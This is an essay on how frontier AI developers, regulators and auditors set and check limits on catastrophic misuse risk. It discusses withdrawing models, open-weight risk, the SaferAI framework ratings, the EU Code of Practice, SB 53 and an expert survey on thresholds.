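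A developer can also revisit an earlier decision when new evidence appears. OpenAI's 2025 risk framework allows it to reassess a model for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under its later governance framework, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk.

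Six months is a long time for a model in wide use, so a developer could also name events that would reopen the decision immediately, such as someone finding a reliable way around a safeguard or more attacks occurring than it had predicted. It should probably choose these events before release, when it doesn't yet have customers who would complain if it withdrew the model.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

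A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it without withdrawing it. The company can close accounts, strengthen filters, remove access to certain tools, or limit dangerous abilities to users it has vetted. These measures can take effect quickly, and the company can reverse them if they prove unnecessary.

Withdrawing a model completely doesn't undo everything. Criminals keep any software flaws they have found and any malicious code they have written. Someone may also have trained another model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation, and that copy will keep working. Withdrawal also harms people who use the model for legitimate work, including defenders. A hospital that relies on it to find flaws might be less safe the next day. Unless the danger is urgent, it will often be better to withdraw access gradually, starting with the riskiest users.

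For a model with public weights, the developer loses most of these options. Suppose the imaginary developer could either run its model itself or publish it. The yearly risk of a billion-dollar attack is 0.4% with safeguards and 2% without them, and criminals can remove the safeguards from a published model. If the developer runs the model itself and withdraws it after six months, the total risk is about 0.2%. If it publishes the weights and criminals use them for five years, the total is:

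1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

The second figure is almost 50 times the first, although the models are identical. It is probably too high, because defences would improve and criminals would eventually move on to better models. But a yearly limit can hide whether the developer is able to end a risk. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore estimate the risk over the whole period in which people are likely to use them.

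After publishing a model's files, the developer can still ask hosting sites to remove them. Removal may put off casual users, but not a determined criminal who can get a copy elsewhere. The developer can also warn the makers of vulnerable software and help them fix the flaws its model is good at finding. Finally, it can decide not to publish a stronger version, which is the only part of the risk it still fully controls.

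## Who sets the limits and checks the estimates

Suppose the imaginary developer would earn $50 million a year from its new model and would have to pay for 5% of the damage that criminals did with it. If it considered only its own profits, it would release the model unless the added damage was more than $1 billion a year, which is over 30 times its own limit of $30 million. Other people would bear the remaining 95% of the damage, and most of them would have no say in the decision.

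A developer could find the risk acceptable without lying, by choosing slightly lower estimates. In the worked example, five estimates are multiplied to give $36 million of damage a year, of which the model adds $26 million. If the developer's staff made each estimate 10% lower, the total would fall to about $21 million and the added damage to about $11 million. Each change would be well within the experts' uncertainty, so a reviewer who looked at the estimates one at a time might not object to any of them.

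Companies also have reasons to be careful, since a disaster could ruin a developer's reputation or lead to much stricter laws. But this deterrent is weakest for the rarest harms. A company that ignores a yearly risk of one in 1,000 has a 97% chance of avoiding the disaster for 30 years, and its managers will probably have left by then.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared what 12 companies had promised. They graded each company's safety framework on 65 criteria taken from Campos and colleagues' proposals. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

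The revised scores are low in all four areas:

| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing and monitoring risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

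The last column suggests that companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, since risk committees and auditors are familiar from banking and nuclear power. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, possibly because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

The companies did especially badly on setting risk thresholds. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company combined a probability with a severity. xAI specified a severity (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack) but not how likely such an attack could be before the company had to act. The study's example of a proper limit is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. The imaginary developer's 0.5% limit has the same form, so the developer would score higher on this criterion than every real company in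 the study.

None of the 12 companies described a process for choosing its threshold, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside advice about it. They also set no measurable targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which people get round the filters. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's safeguards are strong enough for the abilities that trigger them if the company sets no limit or target.

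Some companies weakened their promises between versions of their frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it had dropped this promise by August. Google DeepMind's framework once named the three internal councils that might review its decisions, but the September 2025 version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear reason, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its pledge to pause.

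The rankings deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged only documents, and a company can write a good framework and then ignore it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results. SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. The finding about missing probabilities is more reliable because it depends much less on the graders' judgement.

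### Checks inside the company

A developer's own safety staff have the best access. They can examine an unreleased model, read all the test results and question the people who made the estimates, but their power depends on who can overrule them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory body, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse those decisions. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. No other company in the study scored above 25% for this kind of board committee oversight.

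Banks and other high-risk businesses usually separate the people who take risks from those who question them, and have internal auditors check both. Few AI developers have published such an arrangement. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about training and release and oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having a senior risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

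According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for assurance, at every level of the organisation. This could make it clearer who is accountable for a bad estimate, but those people would all still work for the company.

Ordinary employees are another check, because they may know that somebody has adjusted an estimate to get a model approved. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for letting staff report breaches anonymously, among other protections. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections help only if someone notices the problem and is willing to report it.

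### Outside evaluators and auditors

An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules. Usually neither can stop a release, so their influence depends on what they find and whether they can publish it.

An evaluator's findings depend heavily on their access to the model. An evaluator who can use only the public version may spend most of their time trying to get past its filters and learn little about what the model could do without them. The developer often chooses the evaluator, which version they test and how long they have. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

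Auditors usually see more of the company but may ask a narrower question. G42 promises yearly outside audits of its compliance with its framework. The Anthropic policy in the study provided for outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under a rule like that, an auditor could confirm that the imaginary developer had consulted its experts, calculated the mean and sent the model to the board without asking whether $34 million was a sensible estimate.

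A procedural audit can catch some serious faults. If the developer had run three analyses and reported only the one that passed, its records might show this. A substantive audit would take more work because the auditor would have to redo part of the analysis. For instance, the auditor could recruit new experts to estimate the number of attacks and the chance of reaching the important machines, the two factors that the model raises most. If their estimates were consistently higher than the developer's, the auditor would have reason to doubt the rest of the analysis.

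An evaluator or auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset it. Newman and colleagues make a similar objection to industry-wide safety initiatives, which get nearly all their money from the leading developers.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives outsiders a larger role. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk, although following it is not conclusive proof. Developers that don't sign must show this another way.

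The code requires each developer to set its own limit on risk and defend it. For each risk, the developer must define capability tiers that are measurable, and these may also include risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies will therefore have to decide in advance which abilities are unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

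A developer may use other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but not for the four the code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must explain why its criteria, with a safety margin, keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks.

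Under this rule, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable can't go ahead just because the model would be profitable, but the developer itself decides what "acceptable" means. If the imaginary developer raised its limit from $30 million to $100 million, its model would pass easily. It would have to justify the new limit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, but the code doesn't specify how good the justification must be.

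**Forms of estimate.** The developer must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but can express them in almost any form. The code's examples include ranges of percentages and euros, a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a single word such as "moderate". The imaginary developer could therefore report a 0.4% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack or just call the risk "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable where there is too little evidence for a number, but it makes mistakes harder to detect, because hardly any later event could show that "moderate" was wrong.

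Developers must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation or a new group of users. They must also run a full assessment at least before release and again after certain changes. A model that its developer never plans to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, might never have to undergo a full assessment.

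Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This may be one of the code's more useful requirements, because the AI Office can compare the forecasts with what happens. If a developer's forecasts are repeatedly wrong, the AI Office has good reason to doubt its other estimates.

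**Model Reports.** Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer be valid. The imaginary developer might write that it assumed no more than 330 ransomware attacks a year when making its estimate. If criminals then carried out 400 in a year, the AI Office would have a specific reason to ask for a new assessment.

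The report must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, chosen at random so that the developer can't pick the most reassuring ones. The AI Office can ask for more. It also sees a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, which should show how much the developer relies on the safeguards. The public gets only a summary of the report.

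To help with monitoring after release, developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Where possible, evaluators also see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements address the main gap that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' promises about outside testing. But developers write the criteria for selecting evaluators, and they don't have to give this access if a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

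### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

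This gives the Commission more power than any evaluator or auditor, though not necessarily more knowledge, because its AI Office depends largely on the developer's own report to decide where to look. The Office would have a strong case against a developer that hid a test result or released a model despite judging it unacceptable. It would have a much harder time against a developer that had carefully justified a very loose limit, because the law contains no number to compare that limit with.

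### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 also lets developers set the limit. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophe by its severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage) but sets no probability of catastrophe above which a company must hold back a model.

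According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards runs much less risk of a fine than one that promises that no more than 1% of attempts to get round its filters will succeed, because a test can show that the second company has broken its promise.

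New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and doesn't set a numerical limit either. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Audits could make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they don't set a limit on risk. If auditors only check whether a company keeps its own promises, one with weak promises can pass.

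President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Most companies scored badly on these governance practices in the SaferAI study, so the accord could bring improvement if the companies follow it. But the reported terms don't include a limit on risk, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

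The EU code could also have some influence in the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests it may shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers.

### What experts think about thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set the limits. They invited 379 people, most from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Of those invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, in similar numbers from universities, governments, companies and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped the later questions.

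| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements, the two that participants agreed with most strongly were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Participants also thought that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model had crossed a threshold.

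They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22). Their average rating was exactly zero on whether a model over the limit should automatically stay off the market, mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. They supported separate thresholds for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, with the ALARP principle applied in between, as British nuclear regulators do. They only mildly supported basing the thresholds on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis, and did not support basing them on the risks people take in everyday life.

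People who worked for companies were less keen on outside involvement than everyone else. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while the others gave it 1.33. They were also roughly neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which the others supported. The size of the gap is uncertain because the company group may have been as small as 12 people, since its reported averages are all exact multiples of one-twelfth.

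The survey is good evidence that few experts want companies to set the limits alone, but weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea, because the questions mostly assumed their use. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this. Some participants in a separate public consultation doubted that thresholds would work, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey answers are also two years old and predate the EU code and most current safety frameworks.

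### Public limits or company limits

The best argument for public limits is that choosing an acceptable risk is not a technical question. Engineers at an AI company may know better than anyone how likely their model is to help a terrorist start an epidemic, but this doesn't entitle them to decide what chance of one everyone else should live with. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. If a company makes that decision privately, the people at risk have no part in it and can't vote out those who made it.

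Newman and colleagues add that food and drug manufacturers aren't allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer calculates how often its aircraft's systems will fail, but the FAA sets the limit the result has to meet.

Public limits would also solve two problems that no single company can. The total risk from many developers can be too high even if each one meets its own limit, and only someone with authority over all of them can bring that total down. A shared limit would also protect companies that adopt strict limits, which at present may lose customers to less careful developers.

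Opponents of public limits can reply that regulators don't know enough to set them well. British regulators derived their limit for Concorde from a known accident rate, and the machines they regulated changed slowly. AI regulators have no comparable accident record, and developers learn about each new model months before anyone else. Voluntary standards have also lagged behind the technology. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and cover narrower systems.

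A bad limit could also be worse than none. It could keep useful models off the market if it was too strict, or let a company answer every criticism by pointing out that it had met the government's standard if it was too loose. Either mistake might last for years, because laws are slow to change. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter call for emergency updates in rare cases and regular reviews, for example every two years, though a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

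These objections are strong against writing capability thresholds into law. A rule based on 59 hacking tasks could be useless within months, and the developer's staff would probably notice first. The objections are much weaker against a public limit on harm. People can decide what yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is tolerable without understanding a model's inner workings, and the answer doesn't have to change whenever models improve. The FAA still uses the Concorde values from the 1960s, although aircraft have changed greatly since.

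It would therefore be sensible for a public body to set the limit on harm, after consulting the people at risk, and for developers to set the thresholds for abilities and safeguards that would keep their models within it. Developers could revise these thresholds as often as necessary, as long as they showed the regulator their calculations. The experts in the survey were neutral about a similar arrangement, in which governments set outer bounds and companies choose the individual thresholds. Some may have worried, reasonably, that companies would get round the outer bounds.

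A public limit would make companies more tempted to understate risk, because a company that exceeded it would have to persuade a regulator as well as its own board. The regulator would therefore need analysts who could make their own estimates, with access to the model and the authority to demand data. They wouldn't have to repeat all of the developer's work. In the ransomware example, they could ask a few independent experts about the two or three factors that matter most, and look more closely if the developer's figures were always lower than the experts'.
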